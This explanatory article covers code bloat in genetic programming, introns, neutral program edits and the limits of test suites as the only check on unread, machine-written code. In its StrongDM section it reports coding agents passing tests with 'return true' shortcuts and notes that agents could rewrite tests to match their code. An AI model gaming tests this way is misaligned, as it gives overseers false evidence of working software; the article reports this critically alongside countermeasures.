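# What selection by tests does to machine-written code that humans no longer read

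## Writing code by generating, testing and keeping

Generate-and-test programming produces software by search. A machine proposes a piece of code, or a change to existing code, and a computer runs the result on a set of tests. The system keeps code that passes, discards the rest and repeats the cycle. A test is an input paired with the result the program should give for it, and a test suite is a finite collection of such pairs. Nobody has to understand the code. A person can choose the tests, check the final score and use the program without reading it.

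Since around 1990, researchers in genetic programming (GP) have repeatedly varied programs at random and kept those that score best. Much more recently, some software teams have begun a similar cycle with coding agents, which are language models that edit files, run commands and revise their work over many steps. When nobody writes or reads the code, tests alone determine what is kept. Ordinary teams also rely on tests, but a programmer has written the code and often a colleague has read it, so the tests are one check among several.

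### Breeding programs

GP usually stores a program as a tree. *A Field Guide to Genetic Programming* (Poli, Langdon and McPhee, 2008) gives the example `max(x+x, x+3*y)`, which has `max` at the root, the two additions below it, and the variables and the constant 3 as leaves. Each branch is itself a working expression, so a computer can replace one branch with another and the program will still run.

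A run starts with a population of random trees, which the computer grows from a fixed list of operations, variables and constants up to some maximum depth. A user who knows roughly what a good solution looks like can add trees of that kind to the first population. The computer then runs each tree as a program and gives it a numerical score, called its fitness, for how well it behaves. It picks parents, with better odds for the fitter programs, makes children from them, and measures fitness again. The loop stops when a program is good enough or the run reaches its limit on generations, and the output is the best program found so far. The process is random and, as Poli and colleagues write, can never guarantee a result.

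For example, suppose we want a program that returns the larger of 2x and y, and the test suite has three cases: x=1, y=5 should give 5; x=3, y=1 should give 6; and x=2, y=7 should give 7. Let fitness be the total error, so lower is better. The tree `max(x+x, x+3*y)` returns 16, 6 and 23. Its errors are 11, 0 and 16, so its fitness is 27.

Most GP systems choose each parent by tournament selection, in which the computer draws a few programs at random and takes the fittest. A tiny advantage counts as much as a huge one, which stops one outstanding program from flooding the next generation with its offspring. Because the draw is random, middling programs also have some chance of reproducing.

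The computer can then mutate a single parent by changing it at a random spot, such as by turning the 3 in the example into an x. Or it can hold two tournaments and combine the winners by crossover, which replaces a random branch of one parent with a random branch of the other. The second parent could be the program in the opening figure of the *Field Guide*, which multiplies sin(y−x) by one of two other expressions, depending on whether x exceeds 15.43, and contains constants like 2.3787. It is a fair sample of evolved code, and its purpose is hard to explain. If crossover happens to replace `3*y` in the first parent with the branch `y-x` from this program, the child is `max(x+x, x+(y-x))`, which returns 5, 6 and 7 and so has an error of zero.

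The child is also longer than it needs to be, since x+(y−x) is simply y and uses five nodes where one would do. Yet it has the same fitness as `max(x+x, y)`, and a tournament between the two would end in a tie, because nothing in the score favours the shorter program. The lucky graft is contrived, and a real run may need a great many attempts to produce this program, but the leftover code is realistic. Evolved programs tend to grow, for reasons that GP researchers have debated at length.

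### The same loop with a coding agent

A coding agent starts with a task described in ordinary language and, usually, existing code. It edits files, runs the test suite, reads the error messages and edits again. When the suite passes, the change goes into the codebase, and the next task starts from there. Unlike genetic programming, which varies a population of programs by cutting their trees at random, the agent normally works on one current version, and its changes come from a model that has processed the task description and the surrounding code. Both methods decide what to keep in much the same way.

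The fullest public description of the loop running without human readers comes from StrongDM, a company whose AI team was building software to manage user permissions across connected services. In *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, McCarthy (2026), the company's co-founder and chief technology officer, sets out the team's rules that humans must not write or review the code. McCarthy started the team with two colleagues in July 2025. They tried this approach because of a change that McCarthy dates to October 2024 and a new version of Anthropic's model Claude 3.5. Long runs of automatic coding had previously piled up errors until the product collapsed, but now correct work began to build on correct work.

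The first attempts made little progress until the team added tests, which then caused new problems. A function that contains only `return true` will pass any test that expects the answer "true", and the agent soon took shortcuts of that kind. McCarthy also points out that if the tests sit in the same codebase as the program, an agent with write access to all of it can rewrite a test to match the code. Ordinary GP runs don't have this weakness, because no tree can edit the cases used to score it.

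StrongDM's answer was to check the software with "scenarios", stories of someone using the product from start to finish. The team often keeps these outside the codebase, and a language model judges whether the outcome is acceptable. McCarthy compares this to the holdout set in machine learning, the examples that practitioners keep out of training to measure performance on unfamiliar material. The team computes "satisfaction", the fraction of all observed runs through the scenarios that would probably satisfy the user, instead of a plain pass or fail.

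Keeping scenarios out of the agents' reach makes the check harder to rewrite, and judging a whole user story makes it harder to pass with `return true`. But the loop still relies on a finite number of observed runs. McCarthy also describes scenarios as helping to drive the agents. To the extent that failures feed back into the next attempt, a scenario acts as an ordinary selection test and loses some of its value as a holdout.

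The team built working imitations of Okta, Jira, Slack, Google Docs, Google Drive and Google Sheets, called the Digital Twin Universe, so that it could run thousands of scenarios an hour without hitting the live services' limits. Willison (2026) reports in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software* that coding agents wrote these imitations too, largely from the services' public documentation, using compatibility with widely used client libraries as the standard. Machine-written code is therefore tested against other machine-written code. If the imitation of Slack differs from the real Slack in a detail those libraries don't use, a product can pass every scenario and still fail for a customer.

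McCarthy gives no defect rate, and a founder's account of their own team is weak evidence of quality, though it is good evidence that the practice exists. The programmer Simon Willison visited the three-person team in October 2025 and saw working demonstrations of the agent, the imitated services and a swarm of simulated users. Willison was impressed but remarked that security software is the last thing one would expect anybody to build from unreviewed model output. Willison also had reservations about the expense. McCarthy's rule of thumb is that a team should spend at least $1,000 a day per engineer on model use, which Willison puts at about $20,000 a month.

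### How much code goes unread

StrongDM is at the top level of a scale that the entrepreneur Dan Shapiro proposed in January 2026, modelled on the levels of self-driving cars. *The Five Levels* (Willison, 2026) lists the steps from 0 to 5. At level 0, the model is an autocomplete tool. At level 1, it writes unimportant snippets, which a human reviews in full. At level 2, it works as a junior partner, and the programmer still reads every line. At level 3, the model generates most of the code and the human reviews it full-time. At level 4, the human manages, working on specifications and plans while agents do the rest. Level 5 is the "dark software factory", named after factories where robots work with the lights off. Shapiro knew of only a handful of people working at level 5, all in teams of fewer than five.

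The levels describe a shift in what people spend their attention on, and between levels 3 and 5 they stop reading code. Most of the industry has not gone that far. Google is a useful comparison because it uses AI heavily and has published numbers. In April 2026 its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous autumn, and that engineers had to approve it (EconoTimes, *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*, 2026). In October, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found that AI was automating some components of AI research and development while humans remained involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reported that about 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, still needed a human to steer or contribute.

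The 75% figure measures who wrote the code and the 88% figure measures whether a person steered or contributed to the change, but neither measures whether anyone read it. A person can steer an agent by telling it to try again after only a glance at the result, and an engineer can approve a long change after looking at part of it. Taken at face value, the DeepMind figure means that roughly one change in eight went through without a human steering or contributing, and it doesn't show how closely anyone read the rest. EconoTimes notes that even the share of code written by AI across the industry remains unmeasured, let alone the share that nobody reads. Still, fully unread code was a small-team practice in early 2026, and the amount of code waiting to be read has grown fast.

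### Three sets of programs

Research on random program changes offers a way to describe what the missing reader used to contribute. *Software Mutational Robustness* (Schulte, Fry and colleagues, 2018) defines three sets within the space of possible program texts around an original program. The specification set holds every program that does what it should on every input, whether or not anyone has written those requirements down. The passing set holds every program that passes the test suite. The equivalent set holds every program that computes exactly what the original computes. If the original is correct and passes its tests, all its equivalents are in both the specification set and the passing set. Nobody knows in general how large the overlap between those two sets is compared with the rest of the passing set.

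Schulte and colleagues illustrate the point with a function that receives an array of three whole numbers and returns the smallest. Their first version compares the numbers, and their second sorts the array and returns the first element. We can add a third version that makes the same comparisons as the first in a different order, and a fourth that compares only the first two numbers. Our test suite contains the arrays (1, 2, 3), (5, 4, 9) and (7, 7, 8), with expected answers 1, 4 and 7.

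| Version | The three tests | Result on (3, 2, 1) | Result on (5, 6, 7, 1) | Place in the picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: compares all three | passes | 1 | 5 | all three sets |
| Same comparisons, other order | passes | 1 | 5 | all three sets |
| Sorts, returns the first | passes | 1 | 1 | correct and passing, not equivalent |
| Ignores the third number | passes | 2, wrong | 5 | passing only |

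Each of the three rewrites is a neutral change, meaning that the program still passes its test suite afterward. The faulty version passes because no test case puts the smallest number last. A person who knew the function's purpose would spot that version at a glance, but people disagree about whether reading the code is worthwhile for large programs.

The sorting version differs from the original on arrays of four numbers, which the specification doesn't cover, so a test that required 5 for (5, 6, 7, 1) would reject a correct program. Stricter tests are not always better. Sorting also rearranges the caller's array. If other code relies on the original order, the sorting version breaks that code even though it always returns the right answer. It meets the written specification, but perhaps not what the person who asked for the function intended.

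The loop starts with a program that passes all its tests and replaces it with a proposed version only if that version also passes them all. After a thousand rounds, the program is therefore certain to pass its tests. But the loop doesn't check the specification, so an accepted change may violate it, and a later change may bring the program back into line with it. A GP run with graded scores starts with programs that fail some tests and selects for higher scores, but the same problem applies among programs with perfect scores.

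If one accepted change in a hundred broke something outside the tests, independently of the others, and nothing later repaired it, the chance that the program still met its specification after a hundred accepted changes would be 0.99^100, or about 37%. The 1% rate is only illustrative, and the real rate could be far lower or higher. Schulte and colleagues found that the neutral variants in their experiments often still did what the program was for, and a language model working from a task description does not change code at random. But even at a low rate, faults can accumulate if the loop runs thousands of times and nobody reads the code, because the loop only enforces passing the tests.

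## Why evolved programs grow without getting better

In the early 1990s, genetic programming (GP) researchers noticed that the average program size in a population stayed roughly level for a number of generations and then began to climb rapidly, usually with no matching rise in fitness. Researchers call this bloat, which Poli and colleagues define as program growth without a significant return in fitness.

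Some growth is useful, because a run begins with small random trees and the solution may need more nodes than any of them has. In the earlier example, `max(x+x, y)` has five nodes, so a population of three-node trees must grow to contain it. Growing further, to the nine nodes of `max(x+x, x+(y-x))`, does not improve the result, so that part of the growth is bloat. The boundary is less clear when fitness is a numerical error that can always shrink a little more, because it is a matter of judgement whether an improvement in the sixth decimal place is worth a thousand extra nodes.

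Bloated programs take more computation to evolve and run, and people find them hard to interpret. They may also do worse on new inputs. *On the Generalization Bounds of Symbolic Regression with Genetic Programming* (2026) links this risk to the limit on tree size when the programs are formulas fitted to data. A higher limit gives the search more formulas to choose from, which raises an upper bound on how much worse the chosen formula can do on new data than on the data used to select it. A higher bound allows a larger gap but doesn't guarantee one, so a large program may still work well.

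On average, the usual kind of crossover removes as many nodes as it inserts, so programs don't grow simply because crossover adds code. Growth also depends on selection. *Controlling Bloat* (Silva, 2008), a doctoral thesis that reviews the competing theories, reports an early finding by Walter Tackett that programs grew in proportion to selection pressure, meaning how strongly the system favours fitter programs as parents. When Tackett's system ignored fitness, there was no bloat. So selection makes programs grow even though the score doesn't reward size, and researchers have proposed several ways this could happen.

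### Protection from harmful crossover

In *Quadratic Bloat in Genetic Programming*, Langdon traces one of the oldest explanations to the programmer Andrew Singleton, who saw useless code as padding against harmful crossover. If a program already works well, crossover in its working code will probably do harm, while a change to an intron, a segment that doesn't affect the output, usually does nothing.

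Suppose two programs have the same score and 20 nodes of working code each. The short program also has 20 nodes of introns, and the long one has 180. A random crossover point lands in working code half the time in the short program, but only a tenth of the time in the long one. If every hit on working code ruins the child and every other change is harmless, 50% of the short program's children keep its score, compared with 90% of the long program's.

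This matters most once improvements become rare, because a child that merely equals its parents is then among the best available. More of those children come from long programs, and they tend to be long themselves, so they pass on the same advantage. McPhee and Miller proposed a more general version, the replication accuracy theory, in 1995. As Poli and colleagues summarise it, a program succeeds if its offspring behave as it does, so evolution moves towards bloated programs that copy their behaviour more reliably. However, *On The Nature Of The Phenotype In Tree Genetic Programming* (2024) points out that code which makes a program harder to damage also makes it harder to improve.

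The argument assumes that each child program receives a fixed number of changes, however long it is. Langdon cites Riccardo Poli's demonstration that the advantage disappears if every node mutates with the same small probability. At a rate of 1% per node, both programs in the example have a 0.99^20, or about 82%, chance of keeping all 20 working nodes intact. The long program's introns receive many more mutations, but this no longer reduces the number that hit the working code.

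Experiments have given the theory mixed support. If harmful crossover causes growth, a gentler crossover should reduce it. Tackett tried a less destructive method, brood recombination, and saw no reduction. Tackett thought that useless code spread by "hitchhiking", because it sat next to useful code that selection favoured. A result that supports the theory comes from an experiment by Soule and Foster, described by Silva. They kept a child only if it scored strictly better than its parents and otherwise put the parents back, and programs grew far less. This fits the idea that protection drives growth, because a child that only matches its parents no longer gains anything. But the rule also fills each generation with copies of old programs, and Sean Luke, a critic of the theory, argued that the copies might only be delaying the growth.

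Luke also tested the idea more directly in *Code Growth is Not Caused by Introns* (2000), by preventing inviable code from spreading. Inviable code cannot affect the score however it changes, such as a branch whose result the program multiplies by zero. According to Silva, Luke marked these branches and barred crossover from them, so that they could no longer absorb harmful changes. The marked code became rarer, but the trees grew even more than before. Luke concluded that introns result from growth, since a tree that gets larger for any reason will accumulate more of them.

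The trees in Luke's experiment still contained redundant code like the earlier `x+(y-x)`, but this gives poor protection because a random change inside it can easily alter the result. The trees kept growing anyway, which is good evidence that trees can bloat without much protection from introns. Protection could still be a contributing cause. Soule and Heckendorn later used mutations of single nodes and found that code growth does seem to occur in response to destructive changes.

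Luke (2003), in *Modification Point Depth and Genome Growth in Genetic Programming*, instead tied growth to how deep in the tree a change occurs. Depth plausibly matters because each operation in a tree can lose information about its inputs but can never add any, as Langdon (2017) notes in *Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations*. The effect of a change far from the root must pass through many operations to reach the output, and any of them may cancel it. Only large trees have points that deep, so they can again end up with more undamaged children, even if they contain no strictly useless code.

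### Removal bias

Soule relaxed the strict crossover rule to keep any child that scored at least as well as its parents. The relaxed rule still rejected harmful changes, so padding had little left to protect against. But programs still grew substantially, though less than with ordinary crossover, and Soule inferred that the growth must have a second cause.

The proposed explanation is that crossover can insert more code than it can remove without changing a program's output. In a tree whose operations have no side effects, everything below an inactive node is also inactive, so inactive code tends to lie in small branches near the tips. Suppose crossover happens in an inactive branch of five nodes. It can remove at most five nodes without touching working code, but it can insert fifty without changing the output. Harmless crossovers therefore add code on average. Crossovers that remove large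 pieces would offset this growth, but they are more likely to remove something important, and their children tend to lose the next tournament.

Soule and Heckendorn tested this by comparing the damage from a crossover with the sizes of the two branches. Larger removals did more damage, while the size of the inserted branch made little difference. Removal bias depends on this difference. Growth also fell to a minimum under the strict rule, which keeps only children that improve on their parents and so gives harmless additions no advantage. This further supports removal bias. Luke's objection about copied parents applies here too, but Silva notes that average fitness still improved faster than with ordinary crossover, so the search had not stalled. This weakens the objection but doesn't remove it, because copying can hold down size even in a population that is improving.

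### The greater number of long programs

Langdon and Poli, in *Fitness Causes Bloat*, gave an explanation that doesn't rely on introns. There are many more long programs than short ones. Four two-input operations and six input variables can form 144 different trees with three nodes, 6,912 with five and 414,720 with seven. Above some size, which depends on the problem, the proportion of trees with a given score hardly changes with length, so the number with that score rises about as fast as the total.

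When improvements are hard to find, selection discards the worse programs and keeps those that match the best score so far. Most programs with that score are long, so an unbiased search finds long ones more often. Langdon and Poli compared runs with and without selection on fitness and concluded that selection causes programs to grow.

This theory also predicts how fast programs grow. In earlier experiments, tree depth had increased by about one level per generation. A random binary tree with N nodes has a typical depth of about √(2πN), so N is about the depth squared divided by 2π. Doubling the depth from 100 to 200 therefore raises the typical size from about 1,600 nodes to 6,400. If the trees take on random shapes while their depth increases steadily, their size should approach growth proportional to the square of the number of generations. The protection theory gives no such rate, and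 the compounding advantage it describes had led to false predictions of exponential growth.

Langdon tested the prediction for up to 600 generations on two simple problems. In one, programs had to reproduce the curve x⁴−x² at ten points. In the other, the six-bit multiplexer, a program receives two address bits and four data bits and must return the data bit at the given address. Trees in both experiments took on roughly the depth expected of random trees. Langdon fitted program size to a power of the number of generations. For the curve, the average exponent rose from about 1.0 in the early generations to 1.9 over 400 generations, close to the predicted limit of 2. For the multiplexer, it rose only from 1.25 to 1.5. Whole generations of multiplexer programs had the same score, and Langdon suggested that growth slowed because selection had fewer differences in score to act on.

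The tests covered all 64 possible inputs to the multiplexer, so a program with a perfect score was fully correct. Bloat therefore doesn't depend on gaps in the test suite, and more thorough tests won't necessarily prevent it.

Bloat also occurs in linear GP, where a program is a list of instructions instead of a tree. *Bridging Fitness With Search Spaces By Fitness Supremums* (2025) reports that linear GP programs grew steadily during evolution even though the system was equally likely to add or remove instructions. In the random starting populations for four curve-fitting problems, longer programs had larger errors on average, so length wasn't an advantage in itself.

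However, crossover builds children from parents in the current population rather than drawing them at random from all possible programs, and on average the children are the same size as those parents. The abundance of long programs can therefore raise average program size only if selection also favours longer parents.

### An equation for average size

Poli and McPhee worked out exactly how selection affects average size. In the simplified form that Poli and colleagues give, the equation is:

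E[μ(t+1)] = Σ ℓ × p(ℓ, t)

Here μ(t+1) is the average program size in the next generation, E means its expected value, ℓ is a program size, and p(ℓ, t) is the probability that selection picks a program of that size in generation t. The sum runs over all sizes. The equation holds for any symmetric crossover of branches, which is one where the choice of crossover points doesn't depend on which parent the computer drew first. Such a crossover removes as much code as it adds on average, so the children have the same expected size as the selected parents.

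In a large example population, programs of 10, 20 and 30 nodes have shares of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, so the average size is 20 nodes. The 10-node programs have a fitness of 1 and the others a fitness of 2, where higher is better. The table compares selection in proportion to fitness with tournaments that break ties at random.

| Program size | Share of population | Fitness | Chance of selection in proportion to fitness | Chance in a tournament of two | Chance in a tournament of seven |
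|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.30 | 1 | 0.176 | 0.090 | 0.0002 |
| 20 | 0.40 | 2 | 0.471 | 0.520 | 0.571 |
| 30 | 0.30 | 2 | 0.353 | 0.390 | 0.428 |
| Expected average size in the next generation | | | 21.8 | 23.0 | 24.3 |

To get the proportional figures, we multiply each share by its fitness and divide by the average fitness, which is 0.3×1 + 0.4×2 + 0.3×2 = 1.7. The expected size is then 10×0.176 + 20×0.471 + 30×0.353, or about 21.8. The average size rises because the smallest programs do badly, even though the 30-node programs are no better than the 20-node ones. Stronger selection produces faster growth, which is consistent with Tackett's finding.

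If all three sizes had the same fitness, each size's chance of selection would equal its share of the population, and the expected average size would stay at 20. The average in an actual population would still drift up or down by chance, but it would have no tendency to grow without differences in fitness. More generally, the expected change in average size is the sum of ℓ × (p(ℓ, t) − Φ(ℓ, t)) over all sizes ℓ, where p is the chance of selecting a program of size ℓ in generation t and Φ is the share of programs of that size. For bloat to occur, selection must on average pick some short programs less often than their share and some longer ones more often.

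The equation doesn't explain why selection would do that, but any theory of bloat has to be consistent with it. The protection theory is consistent if short parents have more damaged children and those children are also short. Removal bias is consistent because damaged children have often lost large pieces of code.

### Crossover bias

The equation also led to a newer explanation, the crossover bias theory, published in 2007. Although crossover doesn't change the average program size, it changes how sizes are distributed around that average.

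If every program in a population has three nodes, like `x+x`, and crossover picks each node with equal probability, the children also average three nodes. Of the nine equally likely combinations, five replace a leaf of one parent with a leaf of the other, or one whole tree with the other, and give a child with three nodes. Two replace a whole tree with a leaf and give a child with one node. The other two replace a leaf with a whole tree and give a child with five.

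A program with a single node can't do much. One consisting only of x or y, for example, fails the earlier task of returning the larger of 2x and y. If the single-node programs never win a tournament and the others tie, the average size of the selected parents rises from 3 to 25/7, or about 3.6. Crossover between these parents then produces more tiny programs, selection rejects them, and the average rises again.

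In theory, many rounds of crossover alone would push a population towards a distribution of sizes with many small programs and a thin tail of very large ones. Langdon compared this prediction with populations evolved on the multiplexer. The theory gave about the right peak and matched both tails reasonably well, but the actual sizes differed significantly from it. Groups of trees were more similar in size than random crossover should make them, perhaps because even weak selection still had an effect.

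Crossover bias is a convincing explanation of bloat in ordinary tree-based GP, but it can't explain all bloat. Poli and colleagues describe a simple model by Wolfgang Banzhaf and William Langdon that tracks only a program's fitness and the lengths of its active and inactive code. The model has no trees or crossover, its mutations have no bias towards longer or shorter programs, and it draws fitness values from a bell-shaped distribution. Simulations matched predictions from both the protection hypothesis and the hypothesis that fitness-based selection causes bloat. They show that these mechanisms can produce growth even in a very simple system, but not how much each contributes in a real GP run. As of 2008, Poli and colleagues knew of no single theory that researchers accepted as an explanation for all the observations. Several mechanisms probably operate together, in proportions that depend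 on the system.

### Runs of up to a million generations

In later experiments, Langdon evolved populations for much longer than usual, long enough to see what happens when fitness differences almost vanish. Each population had 500 trees and evolved on the multiplexer, using only crossover and tournaments of seven. The longest runs lasted 100,000 generations, and some programs had more than a hundred million nodes.

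In one run, the entire population first reached a perfect score in generation 312, but the trees kept growing until one hit a limit of a million nodes in generation 5,355. The code that affected the output averaged only about 500 nodes, all close to the root.

Growth continued after every program had reached the same score because crossover still occasionally damaged a child. A third of the generations after the 312th contained only perfect programs, but 28% contained one failing program and 18% contained two. A single failing program among 500 enters only about 14 of the 1,000 tournaments that choose the next parents and loses nearly all of them, so it has no children.

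The failed trees tended to be shorter than average, so leaving them out raised the average size. Leaving out one failed tree of half the average size raises the expected average by about 0.1%, and about 700 such exclusions would double it. A population can therefore bloat considerably while almost all of its members have identical scores almost all of the time.

The same run lets us compare two of the explanations, removal bias and protection. Langdon examined 6,695 children that scored worse than their two perfect parents. Slightly more than half were smaller than the parent that supplied the root, and 30% were larger, so harmful crossovers did tend to remove code, as removal bias requires. But the size of that parent mattered much more. In 90% of the cases, it was already smaller than the population average. In this late phase, small trees were at a disadvantage mainly because crossover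 damaged their offspring more often. This supports a form of the protection theory, although much of the protection came from branches whose output had become constant, not from introns in the strict sense.

In *Faster Genetic Programming GPquick via multicore and Advanced Vector Extensions*, Langdon and Banzhaf (2019) moved to a problem with many more possible scores. The programs had to match the curve x⁶−2x⁴+x² at 48 points, and fitness was the average error. The formula equals (x³−x)², so a tree of fifteen nodes can compute it exactly, apart from rounding. In each of the ten runs with 4,000 trees, the programs grew until one reached a limit of 15 million nodes.

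The programs did improve as they grew. Each of these runs set a new best score hundreds or thousands of times, and most ended with an average error below 0.0001. Some of the growth may have helped to find those improvements, but a program with millions of nodes is bloated for a fifteen-node problem. Between generations 10 and 1,000, program size grew as a power of the number of generations, with exponents from 1.1 to 1.9. In six runs with 500 trees, the exponents ranged from 1.4 to 2.2, and only one run, which was unsuccessful, exceeded 2. Growth was therefore mostly slower than quadratic, as Langdon had predicted.

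One run with 500 trees shows how little selection is needed for programs to grow. Its last improvement came in generation 108,763 and spread through the whole population in about six generations. Over the remaining 2,819 generations, an average of only 0.38 programs per generation scored lower than the rest, or about 1,070 in total, yet the average tree size doubled.

Langdon and Banzhaf then cut the population to 48 to leave room for even larger trees. Four of the eleven runs with this smaller population reached a million generations, and the other seven ran out of memory. The largest trees had almost 400 million nodes. No run solved the problem, and in one the best program from generation 19 onwards returned 0.0769947 for every input. Earlier trees had come close to the target at more of the points, but their average error was higher, so selection eliminated them.

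In ten of the eleven runs with these small populations, the trees repeatedly grew beyond 64 million nodes and then collapsed in size. When trees were this large, crossover often changed nothing that affected the score, and in many generations all 48 programs had identical fitness. Every tournament was then a tie, so the computer chose parents at random and tree size could fall as easily as rise. In the eleventh run, more than 90% of the population settled on trees of just five nodes, which crossover kept copying for the rest of the million generations.

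Langdon had seen a similar random drift when switching selection off in the multiplexer experiments. If such a drift makes every tree tiny, the population may stay small, because crossover has only tiny branches to work with. On the multiplexer, Langdon also found that the working code in very large trees could eventually become so well protected that tree sizes stopped growing steadily and fluctuated at random. On the curve-fitting problem, Langdon and Banzhaf couldn't tell whether bloat would always end this way, because crossover between enormous trees still occasionally produced a slightly better or worse program.

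## Code that the tests cannot see

Large evolved trees can contain a lot of code that doesn't affect the output, as Langdon found on the multiplexer problem. A test suite provides evidence about a piece of code only if that code affects an output that some test checks. Code can fail to meet this condition in four ways.

Suppose a program takes a whole number x and must return 2x+4, which it stores in a variable called r0. The test suite covers every x from 0 to 100. We could add any of the four pieces of code in the table just before the program returns r0, and every test would still pass.

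| Added code | Why the tests still pass | Effect on other inputs |
|---|---|---|
| `if x > x: r0 = 7` | The condition is never true, so the assignment never runs | None |
| `r5 = x * 3` | Nothing uses r5 afterwards | None |
| `r0 = r0 + 5`, then `r0 = r0 - 5` | The second line undoes the first | None |
| `if x == 4096: r0 = 0` | No test uses 4096 | Returns 0 instead of 8,196 |

The first three additions are introns, because they don't change the output for any input. The fourth is not an intron, because it makes the program wrong for one input. It is still a neutral change and counts as unneeded code, since we can delete it without making any test fail. A report of which lines ran during testing doesn't distinguish it from the first addition, because the tests ran neither assignment.

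Whether two lines cancel out can also depend on the type of number. Adding 5 to a whole number and then subtracting 5 restores the original value, so the two lines are an intron. But computers store fractions with limited precision, so a tiny fraction plus 5 may round to exactly 5. Subtracting 5 then gives 0 instead of the original fraction, which makes the same two lines a fault.

An obvious way to look for introns is to delete each statement in turn and rerun the tests. This wrongly identifies the fourth addition as an intron. It also misses the third, because deleting either of its two lines alone shifts the result by 5. Deleting lines in pairs would find it, but a 200-line program has 19,900 pairs, and larger groups of lines can cancel out too.

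### A backward pass for discarded results

Discarded results are easier to find, and we can do it without running the program. They are common in linear GP, where instructions store their results in registers, named slots that later instructions can read. *An Analysis of the Influence of Noneffective Instructions in Linear Genetic Programming* (2022) defines structural introns as instructions disconnected from the main part of the program. GP trees have no structural introns because every node passes its result up towards the root.

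The following program leaves its output in r0:

```
r1 = x + 1
r2 = r1 * 3
r1 = x * 2
r0 = r1 + 4
```

Line 1 seems to matter, since line 2 uses its result. To check, we work from the last line to the first and keep a list of the registers that the output still depends on. At the start, the list contains only r0. If a line writes to a register on the list, we mark the line as needed, remove that register from the list, then add any registers the line reads. If a line writes to any other register, it is an intron, and we leave the list unchanged.

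| Line, from last to first | List before | Verdict | List after |
|---|---|---|---|
| `r0 = r1 + 4` | r0 | needed | r1 |
| `r1 = x * 2` | r1 | needed | x |
| `r2 = r1 * 3` | x | intron | x |
| `r1 = x + 1` | x | intron | x |

Line 2 is an intron because nothing reads r2. Line 1 is an intron because only line 2 reads r1 before line 3 overwrites it. Finding these lines takes a single pass and little compute, so a GP system can remove them before it scores a program. Compilers use the same idea to remove dead code.

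A conditional line may not run, so the register it writes to must stay on the list, and we also add the values in its condition. The pass therefore keeps the line that sets r0 to 0 when x is 4096. Unlike deletion testing, the pass doesn't use the tests, so it never removes code that matters only on untested inputs.

But it also keeps some introns. The next program returns 2x+4 as well:

```
r1 = x * 2
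r2 = x * x
r3 = r2 * 0
r0 = r1 + 4
r0 = r0 + r3
```

The backward pass marks all five lines as needed, since each result feeds into the output. But r3 is always zero, so we could delete lines 2, 3 and 5 without changing the result. We could add a rule that anything multiplied by zero is zero, but it would miss a zero computed as `r2 - r2` or by a longer calculation. No algorithm can find every intron in every program, because that would require deciding in general whether two programs compute the same thing, which is impossible.

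An intron can also become active again, so code that has no effect now may affect what a later change does. If a mutation changes the last line of the four-line program to `r0 = r2 + 4`, the first two lines start to affect the output, the third becomes an intron, and the program returns 3x+7. The 2022 study of noneffective instructions examined the hypothesis that such code serves as an evolutionary memory, storing material the search can use later.

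### Random edits to working programs

Evolved programs might be a special case, because selection favours padding in them. Schulte and colleagues tested how often ordinary programs tolerate a single random edit. They used fourteen production programs (including the text-search tool grep and the database redis), four benchmarks from research on testing, and four sorting algorithms. Each edit deleted, copied or swapped statements in the source code or instructions in the compiled code.

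They defined mutational robustness as the share of edited versions that still compile and pass every test. It averaged 36.8%, and no program scored below 21.2%. The team edited only code that the tests ran, because changes to other code would have passed automatically. For source edits, they also used a compiler that removes dead code and counted versions with identical compiled code only once, which excluded many trivial changes.

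Some of the scores for the production programs may depend more on the kind of edit than on the program. Seven of the fourteen had a source-level score of exactly 33.3%, which is what we would expect if one of the three kinds of edit always passed and the other two always failed. The sorting algorithms and benchmarks don't show this pattern, and they still tolerated more than a fifth of the edits.

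Weak tests explain only part of the result. Robustness averaged 26.7% for the sorting algorithms, whose tests ran every statement, and 29.8% for the benchmarks, some of which had thousands of tests. It averaged 43.7% for the production programs, whose tests ran fewer than 40% of statements on average. Schulte and colleagues considered the difference small, given how much the test suites varied.

The results for the compression program bzip2 also suggest that coverage is a poor guide. One test suite ran 36% of the program's statements and another ran 71%. With the second suite, robustness rose from 33.0% to 46.4% for source edits but fell from 26.1% to 23.6% for edits to compiled code. Coverage measures which statements run, and a test can run a statement without checking its result. When the team checked only that bubble sort compiled and ran without crashing, 84.8% of edits passed. With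 tests that checked the output, about a quarter did.

A manual review of 35 neutral versions of bubble sort, whose edits had passed the tests, found that all were valid sorting programs. Twelve spaced the printed numbers differently, and ten changed internal variables in ways that didn't affect the tested output. Six did extra or redundant work, three had a redundant condition, two returned from a function differently, one had a change in unreachable code, and one had lost an optimisation.

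At least 29 of the 35 still differed from the original in how they ran or what they printed. In mutation testing, researchers make small changes to a program to check whether its tests fail. If the tests still pass, researchers usually take that as a sign that a test is missing. Here, tests that rejected those 29 versions would have rejected correct programs. But bubble sort is only 34 lines long, and its purpose can be stated in one sentence. The team didn't review neutral versions of larger programs such as grep or redis in this way, so the result doesn't show how many of those changes were harmless. The tests for redis ran only 9% of its statements.

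Another experiment showed that neutral versions of a program can differ in which bugs they contain. Schulte and colleagues planted five bugs in each of eleven programs and wrote a separate test for each bug. They then generated 5,000 neutral versions of each program, using only the original tests. For eight of the eleven programs, at least one version passed a withheld test, so it had repaired a bug that the original tests couldn't detect.

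The repairs covered 12 of the 55 bugs and appeared in 207 of the 55,000 versions, or about 0.4%. Only 3% of the repairs changed the line that contained the bug. Most changed other parts of the program so that the bug no longer took effect. The withheld tests checked only for the planted bugs, so the experiment didn't measure how many versions had acquired new bugs.

Schulte and colleagues also let neutral edits accumulate in a compiled version of insertion sort. They kept a population of 100 programs, edited them at random and retained only versions that passed the tests. After 250 rounds, all 100 programs were 250 edits away from the original and still passed. These programs were longer on average and tolerated further random edits better. The same protection effect may contribute to bloat in GP. When the team banned programs longer than the original, robustness still increased slightly,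 so extra length was not the only source of protection.

### How errors fade inside a program

The ten bubble-sort versions with changed internal variables show that a program can hold different values while it runs and still give the right answer. For a test to expose a fault, it must run the faulty code, the code must produce a wrong value, and the error must reach an output that the test checks. Jahangirova, Clark and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Failed Error Propagation in Java Programs*, use the term failed error propagation for cases where the faulty code runs and produces a wrong value, but the error does not reach an output that the test checks.

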